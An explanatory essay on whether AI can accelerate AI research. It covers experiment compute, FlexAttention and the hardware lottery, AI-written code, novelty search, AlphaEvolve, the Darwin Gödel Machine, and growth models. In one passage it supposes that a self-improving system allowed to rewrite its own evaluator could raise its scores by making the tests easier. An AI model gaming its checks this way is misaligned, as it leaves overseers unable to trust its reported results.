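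Faster coding helps least in projects that spend most of their time running experiments. If a project needs four days of coding and six days of running, even instant coding only shortens it from ten days to six. Bugs waste relatively little compute in the largest runs, because researchers usually find them at smaller scales first. One interviewee also counted misguided questions as bugs, and thought that avoiding them would save a great deal of compute. AI can also make runs more efficient by speeding up the software. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol made several such efficiency gains on its own.

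These savings partly multiply. Tests a tenth of the size, combined with early stopping, would cut the 1.2 million chip-hours to about 23,000. But a laboratory can make each saving only up to a point. Once it wastes almost no compute, the number of tests stops growing, and progress slows if ideas are getting harder to find. Forethought accepts this but expects the slowdown to come late. It adds that a laboratory needs only one good way around the limit, such as better prompts and better software around the model, which require little experiment compute. It is unclear whether such improvements would be enough, since a laboratory might exhaust them quickly too. In 2025 Forethought estimated a 10–40% chance that AI research could raise *A* × *T* at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

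### The cost of checking an idea

Catalini describes the problem more generally in a June 2026 essay, *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*. AI makes it very easy to combine ideas, even from distant fields, so the bottleneck becomes finding out which combinations are right. Most distant combinations are worthless and a few are extremely valuable. Without a way to check them, nobody can tell which are which, and each is worth only the average of them all.

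How hard it is to check an idea depends on the field, according to Catalini. In mathematics, checking takes very little effort. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, using methods from algebraic number theory, a seemingly unrelated field. Mathematicians could accept the result because a proof is either valid or not. In business strategy or much of frontier science, a check can take years, and AI can produce ideas far faster than anyone can confirm them, so the speed of checking limits progress.

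Catalini lists AI research among the fields where results are cheap to check, and calls it self-grading. This is true of the speedrun but not of all AI research. Suppose one combination in 1,000 halves the compute needed for a $100 million training run, and the rest do nothing. Finding the good one takes about 1,000 tests. If each test takes five minutes on one chip, at $2 per chip-hour, the search costs less than $200. If each takes 1,000 chip-hours, the search costs $2 million, still far less than the $50 million it saves. But if a reliable test needs 1% of the full run's compute, the search costs $1 billion, far more than it saves.

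So even within AI research, some ideas take more compute to test than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run, where a laboratory can measure the result quickly, than with new network architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. Even when a benchmark takes little compute, its score may not show whether the work succeeded in open-ended projects like those Kirgis and colleagues set their agents, where choosing what to measure was part of the problem.

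Catalini thinks the greatest opportunities may lie in better methods of checking, because one such method makes a whole area of ideas testable. For network architectures, this could be a 10-chip-hour test that reliably predicts the result of a 1,000-chip-hour test. A laboratory with that test could check 100 times as many combinations with the same chips.

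## How software tools widen the range of possible experiments

A good research tool lets a laboratory run more tests and can also change which tests are worth running. These effects enter Weitzman's model in different places.

| Effect of the tool | Place in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment that was already possible gets cheaper | Processing capacity | A faster version of a library |
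| A new kind of experiment becomes practical | Number of ingredients | Software that makes attention over very long texts affordable |
| Researchers can combine techniques without rewriting them | Success rate | A library in which separate changes to attention work together |

In the earlier worked example, 1,000 tests with a 10% success rate gave 100 ideas per period. If each test takes a fifth less compute, researchers can run 1,250 tests and get 125 ideas. A new ingredient creates many new pairs but no extra capacity to test them, so it helps only if those pairs are better than the existing untested ones. A tool can also make ingredients easier to combine. Suppose 15% of combinations are sound, but a third of these fail because the code is too slow or has errors. A tool that prevents these failures raises the yield from 100 ideas to 150.

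### Frameworks, gradients and kernels

Researchers usually write neural networks in an array framework such as PyTorch, a library that treats a whole table of numbers as a single object. One line of code can multiply thousands of inputs by a matrix of weights, and the same line works on different chips.

Training also requires the gradient, which describes how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Frameworks calculate it by automatic differentiation. For example, a model with a single weight *w* might predict *wx*, with the squared error (wx − y)² as its loss. If w = 2, x = 3 and y = 5, the prediction is 6, the error is 1 and the loss is 1. The framework records these steps, then works backwards through them, multiplying their rates of change. The loss changes at a rate of 2 (twice the error) per unit of prediction, and the prediction changes by 3 per unit of *w*, so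 the gradient is 2 × 3 = 6. Lowering *w* by 0.01 should therefore reduce the loss by about 0.06.

A machine learning framework can compute gradients automatically for any sequence of operations if it has a derivative rule for each one. A researcher who adds a skip connection to a network doesn't have to derive new equations for the gradients, which makes techniques much easier to combine. Estimating the gradients crudely, by changing one weight at a time and measuring the loss, would take 124 million evaluations per training step for the speedrun's model.

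A GPU performs each operation with a kernel, a small program for that type of chip. Moving numbers to and from memory often takes longer than calculating with them. If three operations on a million numbers run as separate kernels, the chip reads and writes every number three times, for a total of six million transfers. A fused kernel does all three operations in one pass and needs two million. Compilers such as PyTorch's torch.compile find many of these fusions automatically. Where they can't, specialists write kernels by hand.

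### What a new kind of attention used to cost

Attention is one of the hard cases for compilers. It calculates a score for every pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and uses the weights to average information from the tokens:

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

*Q*, *K* and *V* contain three vectors for each token, and *d* is the length of the vectors in *Q* and *K*. With 65,536 tokens, the table of scores has about 4.3 billion entries and takes up 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. FlashAttention, a family of hand-written kernels, avoids storing this table by processing the scores in small tiles and keeping running totals for the softmax. *Flex Attention* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) explains that general compilers handle this method badly because it requires fusing two matrix multiplications and rearranging the softmax between them.

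Researchers have proposed many variants of attention, but FlashAttention supports only a few. A sliding window lets each token attend only to nearby tokens, ALiBi penalises distant tokens, and softcapping limits extreme scores. A researcher who wanted an unsupported variant had to write a new kernel or accept slow code that used a lot of memory. Each combination of variants might also need its own kernel, and six variants can form 15 pairs.

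Dong's group built FlexAttention to automate most of this work. They noticed that many variants differ only in what they do to the scores before the softmax, so the formula becomes

output = softmax(f(QKᵀ/√d)) · V

and the researcher only has to write *f*, usually in a few lines of ordinary code. For a sliding window, *f* keeps a score if the two tokens are close enough together. For ALiBi, it subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. The compiler translates *f* into GPU code, uses automatic differentiation to produce the code for the gradient, and inserts both into attention kernels that specialists have already optimised. Researchers can combine two variants by applying one function after the other.

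FlexAttention also skips unnecessary work. It divides the table of scores into blocks of 128 by 128 and records which blocks the variant excludes completely. With 65,536 tokens, each row has 512 blocks. If each token can attend only to itself and the previous 1,024, the kernel calculates at most nine of them.

In training tests, FlexAttention ran at 0.68 to 1.43 times the speed of the second version of FlashAttention on variants that FlashAttention already supported. On variants it did not support, FlexAttention was 5.5 to 8 times as fast as PyTorch's standard attention function. Two complicated versions of neighbourhood attention, a method for images, took fewer than ten lines of code each. These are the developers' own measurements, but they suggest that FlexAttention loses little speed on familiar experiments and makes many unfamiliar ones practical. However, because *f* changes individual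 scores, a variant that replaces the softmax still needs a different kernel.

### Two upgrades in the speedrun

The speedrun adopted FlexAttention in November 2024. Record 12 cut the training time by 30%, from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, and METR describes the contribution as essentially a migration to the new library. But the contestant also changed the model. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the sequences that attention worked on grew from 1,024 tokens to about 64,000. The 30% reduction therefore reflects both faster software and an experiment that the software made practical.

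Adopting FlexAttention led to at least three further improvements within two months. Five days later, record 13 gradually widened the attention window during training and cut the time by another 7%. Records 16 and 20 also changed the windows, along with other parts of the program, and cut the time by 4% and 5%.

By comparison, Jordan set Record 7, a month before FlexAttention, by upgrading PyTorch to version 2.5.0, which cut the time by 8%, from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* leaves this record out of its tasks because the upgrade accounts for the entire speedup. The gain was almost purely in capacity, since contestants could do about 9% more runs on the same processors, but the training method, and therefore *A*, stayed the same.

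Compilers can also make experiments slower. In early 2025, compiling the speedrun program took about five minutes the first time someone ran it, and training took only three. The contest doesn't count compile time, but a researcher testing a new idea has to wait for it. One optional compiler setting saved about three seconds of training but added about 25 minutes of compiling, and the contest eventually banned it.

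### The hardware lottery

When tools make some experiments easy to run, other ideas look worse by comparison. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the deep neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept the approach until the 2010s. She attributes much of the delay to the processors of the time, which were bad at multiplying matrices. GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics and video games, happened to be good at it. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Software also contributed to the delay, because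 the main AI languages, LISP and Prolog, suited systems based on logical rules, and most neural network researchers had to use low-level languages such as C++.

This history shows that tools can make an idea far easier or harder to test. It is weaker evidence that tools determined which ideas succeeded, because early neural networks also lacked large datasets. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her more recent example, capsule networks, has the same problem. These image-recognition models run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, and nobody knows how good they would have become on chips that suited them.

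FlexAttention provides a cleaner measurement of this mechanism, which Dong and colleagues call a "software lottery". They tested ALiBi together with grouped-query attention, a design that saves memory. During text generation, this combination ran 5.4 times as fast with FlexAttention as with FlashAttention, because nobody had optimised FlashAttention's kernel for it. Before FlexAttention, anyone who judged the combination by its speed might have rejected it for a reason unrelated to its merits.

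Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* describes a version of the speedrun's code that replaces the Transformer with RWKV-7, a recurrent network. It reached the target loss in 3,200 training steps, compared with 3,242 for the Transformer program it was based on. But the developer called the implementation inefficient and asked for help from people who could write GPU code. The contest measures time, so a design with slow GPU code can't win even if it learns as much from each step. RWKV-7 may also need more arithmetic per step, so better code might not have made it fast enough to win.

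*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating work on ideas that suit existing hardware, as it did when deep learning moved to GPUs. But developers may then neglect alternatives to the Transformer, such as models that generate text by diffusion. FlexAttention makes comparisons between kinds of attention fairer, but it also gives attention as a whole a larger advantage over designs that don't use it.

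According to Hooker, a new generation of chip typically costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and is only worth making if its intended use will last more than three years. That favours ideas that are already popular. Better software is probably the cheapest remedy for this bias.

### A setting that had no effect

Tools can also hide what an experiment did. In the bug that the AI system Station found in the speedrun, the compiled code had silently ignored a setting called window_size while contestants kept setting records. Anyone who changed the setting during those months would have been comparing two runs of the same program. METR doesn't say how many people did so, or why the code ignored the setting. In general, a compiler can treat a value as a constant when it first translates a program, so that later changes to the value have no effect.

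A test like this can do more harm than a crash, because the researcher sees no difference, concludes that the setting doesn't matter, and may abandon a good idea. Luck can also produce a false success. If 20 people test a setting that does nothing, and each uses a threshold that random variation exceeds one time in 20, on average one of them will report an improvement.

A developer's forum post, *Llm.🔥*, describes a more extreme case on Apple's graphics chips. The compiler accepted faulty attention code without a warning, and the program read zeros instead of the real data. Every token therefore received the same weight, and the model learned nothing. The developer could notice the problem because the loss didn't fall, whereas the speedrun program trained well enough to keep setting records despite its own bug. A simple precaution is to give a setting an absurd value first and check that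 the result changes.

### Code written by AI

AI systems now write much of the code at some AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Fortune (2026) adds that the company was preparing to go public at the time, so it had a commercial interest in impressive figures.

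Outsiders have questioned such figures before. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. It concluded that this was true of only a minority of teams and that the company-wide average was about 50%. The later figure of 80% may still be right, since the models had improved by then.

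Another of Anthropic's measurements relates more directly to how long experiments take to run. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. With a 52-fold speedup, a laboratory whose code was as slow as the starting code could run about 52 tests in the time it now takes to run one. Most research code is probably more efficient than the starting code. The agents in METR's July experiment started from a heavily optimised program and gained only 1–1.5%.

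AI systems can also improve kernels. Two of the four speedrun records that credit an AI system involved kernel improvements. For record 60, Intology's system Locus fused the steps of the loss calculation into one kernel, and for record 69, Aster Lab's system Aster improved how kernels access memory. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has also sped up GPU kernels. METR notes that the number of failed attempts and the compute behind the speedrun records are unknown.

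These kernels speed up calculations that programs already did, so they mainly add capacity. Systems that could quickly write good kernels for unusual designs such as RWKV-7 would add ingredients as well as capacity, and weaken the hardware lottery. The speedrun records are not evidence that existing systems can do this reliably.

### More code and more distinct experiments

Eight times as much code doesn't imply eight times as many experiments, because much of a company's code has nothing to do with testing ideas. Some of it is valuable maintenance. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same, and Anthropic cites this as work that would not have happened without AI.

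A count of experiments can overstate the range of ideas tested. Trying every combination of ten values for each of four settings takes 10,000 runs, about as many as Prime Intellect's agents did in May, but all of those runs could test variations of a single recipe. Better tools can also reduce the amount of code an experiment needs. A researcher who replaces a hand-written kernel with ten lines of FlexAttention can test more ideas with less code.

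One Anthropic employee says that people still come up with the ideas, while models implement and test them about ten times faster. If that is typical, AI-written code has so far mainly raised the capacity to process ideas, and only as far as there is compute to run the tests. Anthropic's staff have also used Claude to build exploratory tools they would not otherwise have built. This is better evidence of a wider range of experiments, but the company doesn't say how many of the tools led to a new result.

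Checking the code may become the next limit. Anthropic expects human review to hold back AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Automated review could help. When the company tested its Claude reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. But those bugs had caused visible failures, and a silent error like the one in window_size may be harder to catch.

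## Search by stepping stones

A researcher who keeps only the changes that raise the score can miss good combinations. Suppose two of 50 training techniques each make training 1% slower alone but 5% faster together. A researcher who tests the techniques one at a time will use 50 runs and reject both. Finding the pair can require testing all 1,225 possible pairs. Claude Fable 5 found pairs of this kind in Prime Intellect's speedrun tests.

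A *stepping stone* is a result that has little value for the final goal but makes a later, valuable result reachable. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that measures of progress often fail to reward stepping stones, and that stepping stones are harder to recognise in advance when the goal is more ambitious. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To get free, the person first has to push their fingers further in, which looks like moving away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a search that follows the measure of progress is unlikely to solve it in a reasonable time.

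### Novelty search

Their solution was to ignore the goal. Like other evolutionary algorithms, novelty search makes changed copies of the best members of a population, but "best" here means most different from what came before. It needs three things:

- A behaviour measure describes what a candidate does. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used its final position.
- An archive stores candidates whose behaviour was very unusual when they first appeared.
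- A novelty score gives the average distance from a candidate to its *k* nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population.

The score for a candidate *x* is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ_i), summed over i = 1, …, k

where μ_i is its *i*-th nearest neighbour. In the maze, the distance is the squared distance between final positions. With *k* = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. One that stops 10, 20 and 30 units away scores about 467, so it is more likely to become a parent. If its score is above a set threshold, it also joins the archive.

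Lehman and Stanley compared this with selecting the robots that finished closest to the goal, and with selecting robots at random. A small neural network controlled each robot, and evolution gradually added neurons and connections to it. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal. In the hard one, robots had to explore areas much further from the goal before they could reach it. Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times per maze, testing up to 250,000 robots in each run.

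| Basis for selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Chance | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |

On the medium maze, novelty search tested 18,274 robots on average before it found a solution, about a third as many as the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than chance.

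The researchers gave novelty search some help by choosing which differences in behaviour counted. They compared robots by final position, which determines whether a robot has solved the maze. This measure didn't have to be precise, though. When they divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all robots in a square as identical, novelty search took about three times as long but still worked. When they used distance from the goal as the behaviour measure instead, it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Distance can't distinguish a robot in a dead end from one equally far from the goal on a useful path.

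The maze's outer walls also helped novelty search. Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, so robots could earn high novelty scores by wandering around outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. This supports the main objection to novelty search, that a large space contains endless variety, most of it useless. In machine learning, every new random seed produces a network with different weights, but a thousand such networks would teach researchers very little.

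### Deciding which differences matter

Quality-diversity search was an early answer to this objection. It looks for a varied set of good candidates. MAP-Elites, a well-known version from 2015, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps an archive of the best candidate in each. If it sorts programs into ten ranges of length and ten ranges of memory use, the archive can hold 100 programs. A slow program stays in the archive if it is the fastest in its cell.

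POET, a 2019 system from a group that included Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune, generated new problems as well as solutions. It created obstacle courses while training agents to cross them, and it tried agents from one course on the others, so skills learned on one course could become stepping stones for another. Both methods predate the use of language models in this kind of search, but researchers still use their ways of keeping variety.

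Someone still has to decide which differences count. On the website Picbreeder, visitors decided by choosing which images to breed from. Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, mention Picbreeder as one reason to ask whether setting a goal in advance has a hidden drawback. But people are too slow to judge thousands of candidates, so OMNI ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness") uses a language model instead. The model has learned from a great deal of writing about what people find worthwhile, so it can reject trivial variations that a distance formula would count as new.

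This approach can miss stepping stones, which often look uninteresting until they lead to something useful. A model trained on the judgments of AI researchers in the 1990s might well have rejected deep neural networks. A fixed measure of interest is also a score, and a search can learn to raise that score without finding anything useful.

### Language models as a source of variation

Random edits usually break a program, which made evolving long programs very difficult. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Evolution through Large Models used language models trained on code to propose sensible edits instead. Google DeepMind's FunSearch later used the same idea to evolve single functions of 10–20 lines. It needed millions of samples from a language model, and larger models didn't help.

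Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its successor, which can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. AlphaEvolve does get better with stronger models. This looks like another technique that became much more useful once models were capable enough, although the two systems also differ in other ways. AlphaEvolve works as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluator that scores the results.
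2. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with other programs as inspiration.
3. A language model reads these programs and their scores and proposes edits to the parent. The 2025 version used a fast Gemini model for most suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator tests the new program, starting with easy cases so that bad programs fail early.
5. Promising programs enter the database. It combines ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", which are populations that evolve separately for part of the time.

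One result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. It took 15 mutations to reach the new method, so the system had to build on its own intermediate programs. Novikov and colleagues also found that tracking several scores often improved results on the one they cared about. They suspect that programs that are good in different ways give the language model more varied examples. If they are right, the finding is indirect evidence for keeping stepping stones.

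Google also reports practical gains, though nobody outside the company has checked the figures. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in Gemini training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. *Agentic System for Harder Problems* reports that better scheduling recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources. For example, the scheduler uses machines that have run out of memory but still have idle processors.

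AlphaEvolve helped to train the models it runs on, but this feedback was weak. The kernel figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time, and even a 1% saving every month would shorten training by only about 11% over a year. Like the PyTorch upgrade in the speedrun, a faster kernel adds processing capacity but leaves *A* unchanged.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. Its system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a command line and a simple file editor. The agent can rewrite the code around the model but not the model itself.

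The archive holds every version of the agent that can still edit code, including versions with low scores. To choose a parent, the system gives each agent a weight that depends on its score *a* and the number *n* of working children it already has:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so it is more than twice as likely to become a parent. Every agent has some chance of becoming a parent except those with perfect scores.

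Next, OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's log from a failed task and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes this change into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks first, then on larger sets if it does well. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it performs worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The agents had learned to edit parts of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, which makes them stepping stones in the sense Lehman and Stanley describe.

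### With and without the archive

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed, so their study is one of the more direct tests of the stepping-stone idea.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

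The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it had to continue from the latest agent even after a harmful change. Much of the archive's benefit could therefore come from being able to undo mistakes, rather than from stepping stones. The version that always builds on the best agent can also undo mistakes, so it is a fairer comparison. By that comparison, branching from weaker agents adds about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

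Even this smaller difference is uncertain, because Polyglot scores came from 50 tasks and 8 points is only four tasks. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also favours lucky agents. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best Polyglot agent on the full benchmark, its score fell from 38% to 30.7%. They report repeated runs only for the full system, which averaged 40.7% over three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Always building on the best agent scored 30%, far below that average, so the archive probably helped. But a search that follows the best score may vary more between runs, because a poor early choice can trap it.

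The full system also cost more. One run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the version with no archive and the version where the original agent makes all the changes. Several runs of each version with equal budgets would give a much better comparison.

Later systems have changed how the search uses its archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by its clade (the agent and its descendants). This addresses the stepping-stone problem, since an agent's own score may be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. Hyperagents, another 2026 system, can also rewrite its procedure for making changes, which the original system could not. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share experience. In the original system each agent had only one parent, so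 useful changes in separate branches could not combine, and sharing could bring the search closer to recombinant growth.

### Simple sampling does almost as well

Other groups have built open-source counterparts to AlphaEvolve. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The general approach therefore works outside Google, but these results do not show that the evolutionary part is responsible for its success.

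*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. It compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first generates many separate programs with a language model and keeps the best. The second also gives the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six.

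Reusing earlier programs therefore seems to have helped a little, while choosing them carefully added little or nothing. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so some of these results could easily change. Some problems may also need a longer search. On the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, compared with 438 for both simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve, but it probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

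The way people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) similarly found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

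### Comparison with machine learning research

These algorithms resemble research in several ways. Scientific papers and public code serve as an archive, and researchers often reuse an old result for a purpose its inventors did not plan. Attention, for example, was first added to recurrent networks, and the Transformer later used it in place of recurrence. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, too, a few agents led to many later improvements and most led to few or none, a difference that an average uncovering ratio, *k*, would hide.

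These algorithms differ from research most in having a fixed evaluator. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users supply both working code and the measures to improve. In research, people also change what they measure. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley point out that technology and mathematics as a whole have no single fixed goal. The speedrun has a fixed goal, so these algorithms are a better model of the speedrun than of the field that produced it.

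The language model that generates ideas in the Darwin Gödel Machine is also fixed. Only the code around it improves, and the gains from such code don't always carry over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent. But the best Polyglot agent, evolved with o3-mini, scored only about one point higher than the original when Zhang and colleagues switched to either of two Claude models. The field as a whole can also train better models, change the data and design new chips, none of which this system could do.

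Some evidence suggests that searches within fixed limits level off. Lehman and Stanley note that innovation eventually seemed to slow in Tierra and PolyWorld, two simulated worlds with no goal beyond survival and reproduction. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests, different methods often reached the same bound, and all improved when the problem changed. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent made every change also soon slowed. The full system was still improving after round 56, but 80 rounds are too few to tell how long this would last.

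AlphaEvolve has continued to produce gains on new problems. According to daily.dev's summary of a May 2026 Google DeepMind post, AlphaEvolve doubled the training speed of a Transformer at the payments company Klarna and made one of Google's databases more efficient. These gains came from applying the same method to different programs, each with its own evaluator, so they don't show that a search on one program keeps producing improvements.

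If the evaluator sets the limit, an obvious next step is to let the system change the evaluator. This could open directions that a fixed score hides, as the new formulation of the inequality did. But a system that writes its own tests can also raise its scores by making the tests easier, so someone would still need an independent way to check whether the new results were worthwhile.

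## Can more capable AI raise the returns to research?

An AI system that designs and runs experiments adds to research effort, *R*. That alone does not change the returns to research, *r*, which describe how much algorithmic efficiency, *A*, rises for each doubling of effort, whether people or AI supply it. A stronger claim is that capable AI also raises *r*. Since *r* equals λ/β, AI would have to lower β, so that past progress slows later progress less, or raise λ, so that researchers working in parallel duplicate less of each other's work.

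### More effort or higher returns

The table compares two ways AI might help a field where λ and β are both 1 and *A* initially grows by 100% a year. In one, AI doubles research effort once and β stays at 1. In the other, effort stays the same and β falls to 0.5, which raises *r* from 1 to 2.

| Years | A without AI | A with twice the effort | A with a β of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
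| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 9 | 17 | 25 |
| 16 | 17 | 33 | 81 |

After four years *A* is nine in both cases, compared with five without AI, so knowing only that progress was faster isn't enough to tell which change caused it. Extra effort speeds up the field immediately, and growth then fades as before. A lower β makes no difference at first, but growth fades more slowly afterwards.

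We could not settle the question with yearly data on *A* unless we also knew how effort had changed. A field with a β of 1 would produce exactly the values in the right-hand column if its effort rose every year by half the initial amount. At that rate, effort would triple in four years, which is slower than the recent growth of AI laboratories.

A model can also count the same gain twice. Suppose AI picks experiments so well that 1,000 tests yield 200 ideas instead of 100. Researchers might report that their productivity had doubled, and a modeller might enter this as twice the effort. If the modeller also doubled the success rate, the model would predict 400 ideas instead of 200. Fitting a lower β to the same improvement would be a less obvious version of this mistake.

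A one-time doubling of the success rate leaves *r* unchanged because it affects only the constant in the Jones equation. To lower β from 1 to 0.5, the productivity gain from AI would have to keep growing with *A*, from twofold when *A* is 4 to tenfold when *A* is 100.

### Searching a larger stock of knowledge

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, derived a version of the Jones equation from combinations of ideas, partly to find out where AI would enter it. In their model, *A* is the total stock of knowledge, and a single researcher can draw on A^φ ideas, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can use 10 ideas from a stock of 100 and 100 ideas from a stock of 10,000. The share within reach falls from 10% to 1%, so keeping up with a field gets harder as it grows.

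The accessible ideas can form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations of any size. Most are useless, and researchers have already found many of the useful ones. The number of discoveries per researcher is

δ · (Z^ω − 1)/ω

Here δ is a constant and ω, which is between 0 and 1, describes how well researchers can find good combinations among all the possible ones. (The paper uses different letters for these two.) As ω approaches zero, the expression becomes δ · ln Z, or 0.69 · δ · A^φ. With *L* researchers and some duplication between them, total progress is then

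dA/dt = 0.69 · δ · L^λ · A^φ

This is the Jones equation with φ in place of 1 − β, so *r* is λ/(1 − φ).

The table shows discoveries per researcher when φ is 0.5 and δ is 1.

| ω | Stock of 100 ideas | Stock of 10,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10,230 |
| 0.5 | 62 | About 2 × 10^15 |

Agrawal and colleagues compare the top row to a researcher who starts from a known combination and changes one ingredient at a time. With ten ideas, the researcher can try only ten such changes, out of 1,024 combinations. When the stock grows 100-fold, discoveries rise only tenfold, so the growth rate falls. With ω at 0.1, discoveries rise about a thousandfold and the growth rate increases.

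If ω stays above zero, growth eventually accelerates without limit. Agrawal and colleagues rule this out by assuming that ω falls towards zero as knowledge accumulates, because the number of combinations will overwhelm any search technology. This assumption largely determines how AI affects growth in their model.

| What AI improves | Example | Parameter | Lasting effect on r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to relevant knowledge | BenchSci, which finds suitable antibodies in published papers | φ | Raises it |
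| Prediction of good combinations | Atomwise, which predicts which molecules could become drugs | ω | None |
| Discoveries from a given search | A general gain in productivity | δ | None |

If λ is 1 and better literature search raises φ from 0.5 to 0.6, *r* rises from 2 to 2.5. A system that predicts good combinations speeds up discovery for a while but doesn't permanently change *r*. This is surprising for a paper motivated by deep learning's ability to make such predictions. The result depends on the assumption about ω, which the paper doesn't support with data.

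The model also predates AI systems that do research themselves. A language model trained on most of a field's papers has access to much more of it than a person does, which suggests a φ closer to 1. If φ reached 1, β would be zero and constant effort would sustain exponential growth. But the language model would also have to recall the right result at the right moment.

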